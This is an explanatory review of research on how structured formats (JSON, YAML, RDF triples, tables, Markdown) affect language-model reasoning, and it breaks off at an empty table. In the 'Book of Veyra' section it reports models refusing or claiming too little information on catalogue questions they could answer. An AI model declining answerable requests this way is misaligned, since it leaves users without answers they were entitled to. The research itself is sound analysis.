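# Structured inputs as aids to reasoning in large language models

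## What structured inputs are and why they might help

A structured input is text for a language model that explicitly marks entities, their attributes and the relations between them. Ordinary prose leaves the reader to infer some of those relations. The line "manager: Ana" is a very small structured input. Larger ones include tables, files in JSON (a format programs use to exchange data), and lists of facts from a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts about people, places and things. Some developers give models structured inputs because the data is already in a database. Others convert prose into structured form, hoping the model will reason better when every relation has a name.

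The methods vary widely. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 1,400 papers on choosing and arranging a model's input. *Graph-Assisted Large Language Models* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers graphs that supply facts, organise reasoning steps or coordinate several models.

### Models, tokens and prompts

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. For example, after "so long and thanks for", a model assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of" (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To write an answer, the model picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. A large language model makes these predictions with a neural network that has a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters,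 and is trained on a very large body of text.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words take one token, while the German "Energieinhalt" takes three. Brackets, colons and line breaks also become tokens, so a fact in JSON and the same fact in a sentence reach the model as different sequences.

A prompt is the text a user gives a model to make it do something. A table or graph has to be converted to a string of text before it can go into a prompt, a step called serialisation. The facts in a model's answer can come from its parameters, if it learned them in training, or from the prompt. Reading a prompt does not change the parameters, so the model retains nothing from it after the conversation ends. An out-of-training fact, one that the model neither learned in training nor can infer from what it knows, can come only from the prompt.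 Private emails and puzzles about invented people are full of such facts, and the puzzles make convenient examples.

### One set of facts in four forms

Take these four sentences:

> Ana told Dina that she would manage Ben. Ben shares an office with Carl. Dina trained Ana. Eve trained Dina.

The question "Who trained the manager of the person who shares Carl's office?" is multi-hop, meaning that answering it requires joining two or more facts. Carl shares an office with Ben, whose manager is identified only as "she". The answer is Dina if "she" refers to Ana, and Eve if "she" refers to Dina.

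Linguists call this a problem of coreference. Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same entity. Grammar often shows which earlier mention, or antecedent, a pronoun refers to, because the two must agree in number and gender. In other cases the reader needs knowledge of the world. Jurafsky and Martin discuss a well-known pair of sentences in which a city council denies demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. Readers use what they know about councils and demonstrators to tell that "they" means the council in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, although only the verb has changed. They have no comparable knowledge about Ana and Dina, so they can't tell whether Ana was announcing her own new job or telling Dina about Dina's.

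Now suppose that someone decides on Ana and writes the facts as key-value pairs, each an attribute's name followed by its value:

```
person: Ben
manager: Ana
shares office with: Carl

person: Ana
trained by: Dina

person: Dina
trained by: Eve
```

JSON adds punctuation that a program can parse. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines an object as an unordered collection of name/value pairs inside curly brackets, and an array as an ordered list inside square ones. A value can itself be an object or an array, so records can nest:

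```
{
  "Ben":  {"manager": "Ana", "shares_office_with": "Carl"},
  "Ana":  {"trained_by": "Dina"},
  "Dina": {"trained_by": "Eve"}
}
```

To nest data, the writer must choose which items go inside which. Here Carl has no record of his own, and his name appears as a value inside Ben's record. The question starts from Carl, so a reader has to find his name there and work outwards.

A JSON schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and nesting that a JSON object must have. *JSON Schema*, a working draft by Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), describes a schema as a JSON document that a validator uses to accept or reject other JSON documents. A schema for the example might require every "manager" to be a string. Both "Ana" and "Dina" would then pass, because the validator checks the object's form and not whether it names the right manager.

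The same facts would also fit a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, though most of the cells would be empty. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes how awkward tables become as data grow, using the example of an imaginary tourist board. The board starts with a table of events that has one column each for name, venue, type, start and end. It then has to redesign the table repeatedly, because some events turn out to have two names or several venues and others have no date yet. It ends up with what amounts to a list of separate two-place relations.

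A triple records one such relation as subject, relation and object:

```
(Ana,  manages,            Ben)
(Ben,  shares office with, Carl)
(Dina, trained,            Ana)
(Eve,  trained,            Dina)
```

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, maintains a data model of this kind called the Resource Description Framework (RDF). W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) defines a graph as a set of triples. The entities become nodes, and each relation becomes a labelled arrow from its subject to its object. An entity that occurs in two triples is a single node, which W3C points out makes it possible to find connections between triples. Answering the question about Carl's office means following the graph from Carl to Ben to Ana to Dina. This path goes against every arrow, because the triples run from manager to managed and from trainer to trainee. The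 key-value version uses "manager" and "trained by" instead, so its last two steps run forwards.

A knowledge graph is such a graph on a larger scale, with nodes for real-world entities and labelled edges for the relations between them. Hogan and colleagues note that researchers still dispute the exact definition. Volunteers build Wikidata, a prominent public knowledge graph, and many companies keep private ones. Adding a fact means adding an edge, and unknown facts have no edge.

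### A triple needs a decision about "she"

All three structured versions have "Ana" where the prose has "she", so whoever wrote them had to decide who "she" was. If the writer had seen the staff list, a model that reads the triples can answer "Dina" with good reason. If the writer guessed, the model receives a definite statement that may be false, with no sign that the name was a guess. This could well be worse than the original, because a careful reader of the prose can at least reply that the answer depends on who "she" is.

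So the triple helps only if its writer knows which reading is right. If the writer guesses correctly with probability *p*, a model that reasons flawlessly from the triples answers correctly with probability *p*, which is no better than a model that reads the prose and picks the right reading equally often. A program or language model that converts the prose automatically has the same limit, because it has only the four sentences to work from, and they don't show which reading is right.

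The triple also differs from the prose in a second, less obvious way. In the prose, Ana told Dina about a plan for the future, but in the triple, it is a fact that Ana manages Ben now. In RDF, asserting a triple means claiming that its proposition is true, and asserting a graph means claiming that all its asserted triples are true.

RDF has ways to avoid this choice. A blank node stands for something without identifying it, so a writer can use one to record that somebody manages Ben, but this loses the fact that the candidates were Ana and Dina. RDF 1.2 also lets a writer place one triple inside another without asserting the inner one. In W3C's example, a graph records Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting that it is. A writer could record both readings of "she" this way, as two unasserted candidates. This would be faithful to the prose, but it would leave the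 model with the same ambiguity in a longer input.

Plain JSON offers less help. Ben's record could list "manager" twice, but Bray warns that programs behave unpredictably when a key repeats, and many keep only the last pair. An array containing both people's names suggests that Ben has two managers.

### Three possible sources of a gain

Suppose a model answers more questions correctly from triples than from prose. There are at least three possible reasons.

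The triples may contain new information. If their author looked up the staff list, the improvement comes from the lookup, and the sentence "Ana will manage Ben" might have worked just as well. The same problem applies to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches relevant text and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Jurafsky and Martin recommend RAG for cases where the model's parameters fall short, such as questions about medical records, company documents and last week's events. Some systems retrieve from an existing knowledge graph (KG-RAG), and others first build a graph from a collection of documents and retrieve from that (GraphRAG). When such a system beats a model that works alone, the model has received both extra facts and a new format, so either could explain the improvement.

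Or the triples may state relations that were only implicit in the prose. Sharing an office is mutual, so "Carl shares an office with Ben" adds no fact to the example, but it puts the relation in the direction the question needs. This may help because the model has fewer inferences to make and so fewer to get wrong. On a multi-hop question with three steps, a model that has an independent 90% chance of getting each step right gets all three right only about 73% of the time.

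However, a model can state some of these relations itself. In chain-of-thought, a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer, for instance "Ben shares Carl's office; Ben's manager is Ana; Dina trained Ana". Users once had to prompt for these steps with worked examples, but developers now train models to produce them by default, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. Explicit relations in the input probably matter less to a model that spells them out anyway, but this is a guess that needs testing.

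The remaining possibility is that the notation itself matters. The model may do better with one syntax than another even when both give the same facts and spell out the same relations. This idea makes little sense for conventional software. W3C allows the same RDF graph to be written with different abbreviations and a different order of triples, and treats these differences as irrelevant to the graph's meaning. Dusseault and colleagues require validators to return the same result whatever the spacing. A language model comes with no such guarantee, because every change of syntax changes the sequence of tokens it predicts from, and its training may have included far more text in one format than in another.

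### Holding the content fixed

A content-matched comparison tests versions of a prompt that present the same facts in different forms. Without one, new information can account for any improvement. Suppose there are a hundred puzzles like Ana's, with each reading of "she" correct in half of them and nothing in the text to show which. Someone reading only the prose can expect to score no better than 50%. A competent model given triples from someone who knows the answers may score 100%, even if the triple format itself doesn't help. Testing more puzzles or more models would not expose the problem, because information and form would still change together.

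The remedy is to change one thing at a time. In the table below, the "plain sentences" are "Ana manages Ben. Ben shares an office with Carl. Dina trained Ana. Eve trained Dina."

| One version | Other version | What could explain a difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prose with "she" | Triples that name Ana | Information, explicit relations or notation |
| Original prose with "she" | Same prose with "Ana" in place of "she" | Information |
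| Plain sentences | Plain sentences plus "Carl shares an office with Ben" | An explicit relation |
| Plain sentences | The same four facts as triples | Notation |

The last two rows are content-matched. The last row also keeps the direction of every relation the same, unlike a comparison between the plain sentences and the JSON above, where "trained" becomes "trained by".

RDF has a strict criterion for equivalence that also works reasonably well for judging whether two versions of an input hold the same facts. Two graphs are equivalent if each entails the other, so that no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false. By that standard, "Ana told Dina that Ana would manage Ben" is not equivalent to the triple (Ana, manages, Ben), because Ana could have been mistaken.

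The criterion is harder to apply when a reader must use knowledge of the world. The sentence about the permit does not entail that the council feared violence. A strong model will infer this anyway, so a triple naming the council only saves it a step, but the same triple adds information for a weaker model that would have picked the demonstrators. Whether an input adds information can therefore depend on the model, which is reason enough to expect some gains to shrink or vanish on the same test with a better model.

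## How a model links names to facts in its context

To answer "Who manages Ben?", a model must return the manager in Ben's record, not Carl's. In a staff list of twenty people, the word "manager" occurs twenty times, and most of the names are plausible answers. Researchers use the term "binding" for keeping each name attached to its own attributes. A model can fail at this even when the list states every fact explicitly, which limits how much structured input can help.

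For each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state and revises it over a series of layers. A step called attention copies information into a token's hidden state from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. The hidden state of the question's last token must contain enough information to predict the answer.

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested binding on a simple structured input. They gave 16 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, eight key-value pairs that each matched a noun to an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 97.9% of the questions correctly, but 14 of the 16 models got more than 30% wrong. In about 32% of the cases that a model got wrong, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read an answer off a hidden state) recovered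 the correct action, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight actions. So in at least some of these cases, the model had the right binding but failed to use it.

### Three ways to find the answer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) identify three mechanisms that models use to look up a fact bound to a name. Suppose "Tim loves tea" is the last of four similar clauses, and the question is "What does Tim love?"

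With the positional mechanism, the model uses the name to determine that the answer is in the fourth clause, then retrieves the drink from that clause. Earlier studies explained retrieval mainly this way. Their best evidence came from lists of only two or three clauses, and position predicted answers poorly in longer lists.

With the lexical mechanism, the model searches by the name itself. "Tea" comes after "Tim", so the hidden state of "tea" can hold a copy of "Tim". When the question mentions Tim, attention can use this copy to find "tea".

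This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because the answer now comes first in its clause. The model reads "Tim" before "tea", so the hidden state of "Tim" contains nothing about tea. In the reflexive mechanism, the model stores a pointer back to "Tim" at the word "tea" as it reads it. When "tea" appears in the question, the model uses it to retrieve that pointer, which leads to the answer.

All three normally lead to the same word, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by running a model on two texts and copying the hidden state of the last token from the second run into the first.

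| | First run | Second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clause 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Clause 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Clause 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Clause 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Normal answer | tea | pie |

After the swap, the model finishes the first run with information from the second. If that information is a position ("clause 2"), the answer becomes "jam". If it is the name "Ann", the answer becomes "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first text. If it is a pointer to "pie", the answer becomes "pie".

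The result in the last case could also mean that the researchers had simply copied the finished answer. To check, they changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word missing from the first text. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, did not answer "cod" after this swap, but it did when they made the swap one layer later. So the hidden state at the earlier layer held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text, and the answer itself appeared only in the next layer.

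With twenty clauses, position almost entirely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers when it indicated the first or last clause, but accounted for only about 20% of them when it indicated a clause in the middle. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the indicated one, as if the position were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence there, the lexical one mostly when the answer came last in its clause and the reflexive one when it came first.

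The researchers then fitted a formula that gives each clause *i* a score:

$$Y_i = w_{pos}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{lex}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{ref}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate, and the *w* terms are fitted weights. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring clauses, and its width σ depends on where in the list it is centred. Each of the other two terms raises the score of only one clause. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for similarity to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every clause the same probability (0.50).

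The main pattern held in nine models from 2024, which have 2 to 72 billion parameters and belong to the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The tests covered ten tasks, but only two of the models ran on all ten, and only two of the tasks were used to test every model.

Position fails in the middle partly because the hidden states for middle clauses look alike. A classifier could easily tell the first and last clauses from the rest, but those in between overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of clauses. When the researchers padded short lists with filler sentences to match the length of a twenty-clause list, the results still depended mainly on the number of clauses. With 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the positional signal nearly vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first clause, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. These findings don't explain why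 training leaves models with such an imprecise record of position.

### Explicit names and repeated keys

These findings suggest two predictions about structured inputs, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested neither of them.

Explicit names should help most in the middle of a long list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms need a word to match. In a swap where the copied name or pointer referred to a word missing from the first text, Gemma 2 2B relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the indicated clause. Replacing "she manages him" with "Ana manages Ben" gives the model two names to match. However, a model reading "she" may well copy "Ana" into the pronoun's hidden state, which would make the name available anyway.

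Separate statements may also help by giving each relation its own words. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where "food" is part of two bindings at once. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled with questions about them. A list of triples would avoid the problem by repeating "food". But the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle the original sentences, so they have less to gain from triples.

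The other prediction is that if models track position poorly, they should make more mistakes as the number of values listed for the same name grows. Suppose a log lists Ben's manager as Ana, then as Dina, then as Eve. "Ben" now matches three lines, and only their order shows which is current. All the names and values in the study were distinct, so it did not test this case. A field name that recurs in every record, such as "manager", is probably harmless as long as each record also has its own name. One of the ten tasks was a Python dictionary with the same field names in each record, and both models tested on it showed the usual pattern.

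Two studies found that models become less accurate at recalling a key's latest value as the number of earlier values grows. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "tools" and "landform", and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, even when the researchers kept the input length constant. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300. Of the errors, 56% were other values of the same key, and only 0.2% were invented values.

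The results only partly match the prediction, because all 39 models recalled the first value better than the latest, while in the swap experiments position had a strong effect at both ends of a list. Neither study looked inside the models, so the connection to the three mechanisms is a guess. Reasoning models, which rely on long chains of thought, had no general advantage on the latest value. OpenAI's o1 tied for the best score on first values but came 35th on latest ones. The weakness isn't universal, since Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on both.

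Repeated names also cause errors in practice. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports tests in which models that act through software chose the right tool for sending an email but wrote to the wrong person named Alex. A staff number would distinguish people who share a name, but arbitrary identifiers have drawbacks too.

### Writing a relation and following it

Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, compared two tasks for a model: writing a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend" as a formula, friend(parent(amber)), and naming the person it refers to. Their test, the Personal Relation Task, describes a world of six people by listing who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child. Every prompt includes the full list and a worked example. In half of the prompts, arbitrary letters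 stand for the people and relations in the answer, such as *h* for Amber and *x* for friend, and the model has to work out each letter's meaning from the prompt.

The researchers gave 1,280 prompts to each of five models from 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The models wrote the correct formula in 95.0% of cases but named the right person in only 79.8%. They scored 95.1% in English and 79.7% with arbitrary symbols.

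Most of both gaps comes from a single combination, as the averages of the five models' published scores show:

| Relations in the phrase | Person, English | Person, symbols | Formula, English | Formula, symbols | All prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.5% | 84.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 66.8% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 58.0% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 86.0% |
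| 5 | 86.5% | 55.8% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 82.4% |

In English, the models were nearly as good at naming the person as at writing the formula, at least up to four relations. With symbols, writing the formula stayed easy, but naming the person became much harder with every added relation. This fits what each task requires. A model can write the English formula by rearranging the words of the question, without consulting the list of relations. To write the symbolic formula, it has to look up each letter, but it doesn't have to work out who anyone's parent is. Only naming the person requires following the relations, and with symbols the model also has to translate. Because the symbolic version adds steps as well as unfamiliar labels, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed to the difficulty.

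Writing a relation in formal notation and following it are therefore separate abilities, so a model that converts prose into correct triples may still fail to follow the relations in them. The results also give some reason to prefer names to codes in a structured input. If a database identifies Ana as E0417, replacing the code with her name before the record goes into a prompt may help.

The 32 people in the human experiment showed the reverse pattern, with 82.8% correct for the person and 71.1% for the formula. They saw only phrases with two relations. They also picked the person from a menu but had to type the formula, which may have widened the difference. Most of the difference again came from the symbolic formulas, of which people wrote only 53% correctly. In English, they did slightly better on formulas than on persons (89% against 84%), though this could be noise.

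Training a model to reason seems to help it follow relations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B with such training. On the hardest prompts, which used symbols and five relations, it named the right person 77.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the original model. With two relations, the models were about equal. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits the idea that following relations requires getting many small steps right.

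### The order of the facts

The triples of a graph have no set order, but a prompt has to list them in one. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order matters. They gave models logic problems built from made-up rules of the form "If A, then B" and asked them to write out a valid proof. One version of each problem listed the rules in the order the proof uses them, and the other versions reversed or partly shuffled them.

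All four models did best with the rules in proof order. On problems with twelve relevant rules and no irrelevant ones, GPT-4-turbo scored 96.5% in proof order and between 76.0% and 84.5% in the other orders. PaLM 2-L fell from 88.0% to 57.5% when the rules were reversed, and GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 30.0% to 2% or less in every other order. The most common error was inventing a fact. The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to apply rules in the order given, so when the next rule doesn't yet apply, they make up the facts it requires. For the question about Carl's office, the equivalent of proof order would be the triple about Ben and Carl, then the one about Ana and Ben, then the one about Dina and Ana.

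The team also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop probably overstates the typical effect, because the researchers looked for an ordering of each problem that made a model fail.

Putting premises in proof order doesn't always help either. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests with one general premise and one specific one. On one type of inference, putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's.

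It is unclear whether newer models still depend on order. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described queues of 4 to 1,024 people with lines such as "James is in front of Andrew", and asked whether one person was in front of another. Reshuffling the lines barely affected GPT-4.1 (93.1% before, 93.2% after) or GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting (94.1% and 93.6%). However, both orders were random, so the comparison doesn't test whether proof order would have helped. The questions were also always about the two people at the ends of the queue. A single line about one of them is enough to answer, so a model could skip the chain of steps in which order ought to matter.

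Reasoning made a large difference in the same test. On the original prompts, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% without reasoning and 99.9% at high effort. At high effort, it also scored 99.4% on versions with reshuffled and partly reworded lines. With 2,048 people, its high-effort scores were 94.0% on the originals but only 65.0% on the altered versions. Jiang and Zhai distributed the rewording differently at that size, so length may not be the only cause of the drop. Reasoning models can evidently cope with a lot of disorder, but whether they still do better with facts in proof order remains open, because Chen and colleagues tested no reasoning models and Jiang and Zhai did not test proof order.

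A model can also keep track of order without depending on it for its answers. Tao (2026) gave 16 small models the same arithmetic rules in 50 different orders in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*. The more accurate models tended to have hidden states that distinguished the orders more sharply. This is only a correlation, and it weakened on problems with more steps, but it suggests that accurate models don't succeed by converting every list into one standard form.

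The direction of a relation mattered more than its place in the list. Jiang and Zhai kept the lines in order but reversed the wording of each, so that "James is in front of Andrew" became "Andrew is behind James". The facts were the same and the question was still about who was in front, but GPT-4.1's score dropped to 84.1% and GPT-5's to 82.4%. The switch from "trained" to "trained_by" in the JSON about Dina and Ana could therefore change a model's score by itself.

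## The same facts in JSON, YAML, Markdown, tables and prose

Rewriting "trained" as "trained by" changes a fact's wording, so a test of notation alone has to keep the words and change only the syntax around them. Suppose that Ben and Carl work in office 12, Ana manages Ben and Dina manages Carl. In YAML, a notation that shows structure through line breaks and indentation, the records look like this:

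```
- name: Ben
  manager: Ana
  office: 12
- name: Carl
  manager: Dina
  office: 12
```

Markdown adds light markup, such as headings and bullets, to plain text. It also allows tables:

```
| name | manager | office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben | Ana | 12 |
| Carl | Dina | 12 |
```

Since at least 2023, researchers have tested models on the same content in different formats. The differences they find are mostly smaller in stronger models, but a few are still large, and no format is best overall.

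### Early tests of prompt formatting

The first large test was *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). It varied only trivial details, namely the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For example, "Passage:" and "Answer:" might become "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER" with a different separator. With ten formats per task, the best and worst scores differed by a median of 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. A typical change of format has a smaller effect than these figures suggest, because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of formats tried.

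Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points, switching to a different format gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time. So comparing two models in a single format can lead to the wrong conclusion about which is better.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested four OpenAI models from 2023 with the same instructions, examples and questions written as plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown. GPT-4 Turbo did better with Markdown, scoring 81.2% compared with 73.9% for JSON.

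The paper's abstract reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance varied by up to 40% when it translated code between programming languages. The largest gap for that task in the main results is only 11.9 points (78.4% with JSON, 66.5% with plain text). The abstract also describes GPT-4 as more robust than GPT-3.5, which is true with one big exception. Averaged over the seven tests in the main results, the gap between the best and worst notation was about 11 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for GPT-4 Turbo. For an older GPT-4 version, the average gap was 13 points, but only 6 without HumanEval, a test of writing short programs on which it scored 76.2% with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. A drop that large may have more to do with how the model wrote its answers than with how it read the questions. For instance, a correct program wrapped in JSON could fail a check that expects bare code, though this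 is a guess.

Sclar and colleagues reformatted only the examples and questions in a prompt, while He and colleagues reformatted the whole prompt, including the instructions. Neither study directly tests whether a model reads a set of facts better in one notation than in another.

### Tables and regular wording

In *Better Think with Tables*, Heo and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, on records about footballers, films and personal details. The models received the records either as prose, trimmed so that it contained nothing extra, or as a table with one row per record. They then handled requests with two conditions, such as listing the players who are Argentinian and left-footed.

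The often-cited 40.29% average improvement from tables is a relative gain, equal to 5.34 points in absolute terms. Nearly half of those points came from one type of request, replacing a value in every matching record. The average score on these updates rose from 8.5% to 20.5%, and about half of that rise came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which went from 21.9% to 70.4%. Scores on requests for a sum or for the highest value rose by only about 1 point.

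The most informative part of the study compares the table with increasingly regular prose. Ordinary prose might say that one player "wore jersey number 7" and that another plays "with uniform number 10", and it might mention nationality first for one and last for the other. The researchers first fixed the order of the attributes, then the wording too, so that every player had an identical sentence with different values. These are the average scores on the football data:

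| Request | Varied prose | Fixed order | Fixed order and wording | Table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List matching players | 68.3% | 69.5% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Delete matching players | 43.2% | 43.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| Update matching players | 12.7% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 29.8% |
| Find the highest value | 30.9% | 29.9% | 32.0% | 31.3% |
| Add up values | 13.9% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

For listing players, the table scored 5.7 points higher than varied prose, and consistently phrased sentences alone gave 2.3 of those points. For sums and highest values, consistently phrased sentences did slightly better than the table. Updates were the only task where nearly all of the gain required the table. All four versions have the same facts and state every relation, so some of the apparent benefit of tables comes from consistent phrasing, which is also possible in prose.

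More formal notation didn't always help either. When the researchers deleted some attributes at random, GPT-4o was worse at listing players from JSON or triples than from prose, while the table still gave the best results. Oh and colleagues suggest that tables help a model focus on the relevant content. In Llama 3.1 70B, attention to the relevant parts of the input was about twice as high with tables as with prose. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the extra attention caused the better answers.

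### The Book of Veyra

All of these models are now old, and none of the tests varied the amount of text much. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested newer models on inputs of very different lengths. The input was the Book of Veyra, a catalogue of 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated it from random tables, so no model could have learned its contents in training. Each entry has a unique name and a fixed set of attributes, such as a system's star, discoverer and founding year.

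Eliav produced four versions with the same facts:

- The Markdown version has a heading for each entry and a bullet for each attribute, with the attribute's name in bold.
- The plain version has the same lines without the markup.
- The prose version turns each entry into flowing sentences.
- The table version gives each entry its own two-column table of attributes and values.

Eliav treats the plain version as unstructured, but its lines are still key-value pairs. Only the prose version lacks explicit structure.

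The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. They received excerpts of six nominal lengths, from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and answered questions such as "What is the name of the star in the Flasb system?" Only Sonnet and Gemini could take the two lengths above 128,000 tokens. Each length had 20 such questions, and each model answered every question three times per version.

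Up to 64,000 tokens, the notation made no visible difference, because every model scored between 98% and 100% with every version. The scores separated only in longer inputs:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain | Prose | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128k | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256k | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512k | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |
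| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256k | 90.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512k | 100.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| Tokens relative to plain | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

Before the experiment, Eliav set out two possible outcomes: every structured version would beat prose, or tables would beat everything else. Neither happened. Prose had the best score, or tied for it, in two of the five rows. The plain version was the worst for Sonnet at 256,000 tokens and the best at 512,000. Eliav describes tables as the worst or joint-worst format in two of these rows, but they didn't have the lowest score in any of them.

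The samples are small, so most of these differences deserve little weight. Each question is worth five points, and asking it three times doesn't make it three independent questions. Gemini's gaps of 5.0 and 6.7 points amount to about one question. Its apparent improvement with Markdown between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens came from a change of questions. When Eliav asked a fixed set of 20 questions, the scores were near the maximum at both lengths.

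Haiku's result is much harder to dismiss, because it got 38.3% with the plain version and at least 81.7% with every other version. Length can't be the reason, since the plain version was the shortest. The Markdown version differs from it only in markup, so headings and bold type were apparently enough to more than double Haiku's accuracy. Headings may make it easier to tell where one entry ends and the next begins when thousands of entries use the same attribute names. If so, Sonnet should also have benefited from headings at 512,000 tokens, but it did better without them.

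At that length, about three quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers with Markdown were statements that it had too little information. Excluding those, it was right about 89% of the time, close to its overall score with the plain version. The notation may therefore have had more effect on whether Sonnet gave an answer than on whether it could find the fact.

Refusals also rose in the rest of the test. Some questions contained a false figure for the model to correct, and Haiku declined to answer 89.6% of these at 128,000 tokens and none at 2,000. Sonnet declined 78.8% at 512,000. No model invented an answer in 5,760 attempts at questions about facts missing from the catalogue, but a model that refused every question would also get a perfect score on these.

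In a second experiment, Eliav put between 10 and 160 rules in the prompt, such as words to include or avoid, and asked for a short essay. With 80 rules, almost no essay followed all of them in any notation. Four of the models followed about the same share of rules in every version. The exception was Gemini, whose share with 80 rules was 10.7 percentage points lower in prose than in plain lines, and 15.0 points lower in a table. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only what looked like a leaked fragment of its internal checking. Moving the rules between the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and the user's message changed compliance by up to 8.7 points, and the better position depended on the model.

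The catalogue questions only required looking up a single fact, so the results say little about multi-hop questions.

### Database descriptions and checklists

Writing a database query requires connecting facts, because the model has to work out which tables hold the data and how they are linked. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 models in 9,649 runs, of which 8,401 involved writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. The rest only tested whether a model could navigate a large database description. The main experiment used a retail database with 24 tables and 100 questions. Models received the database description in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON, a compact notation meant to save tokens.

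When models looked up the description in files, average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.484). If the notation had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur about half the time. This doesn't rule out a small effect, and an average over 11 models can hide opposite effects in different models.

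| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON | Best minus worst (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
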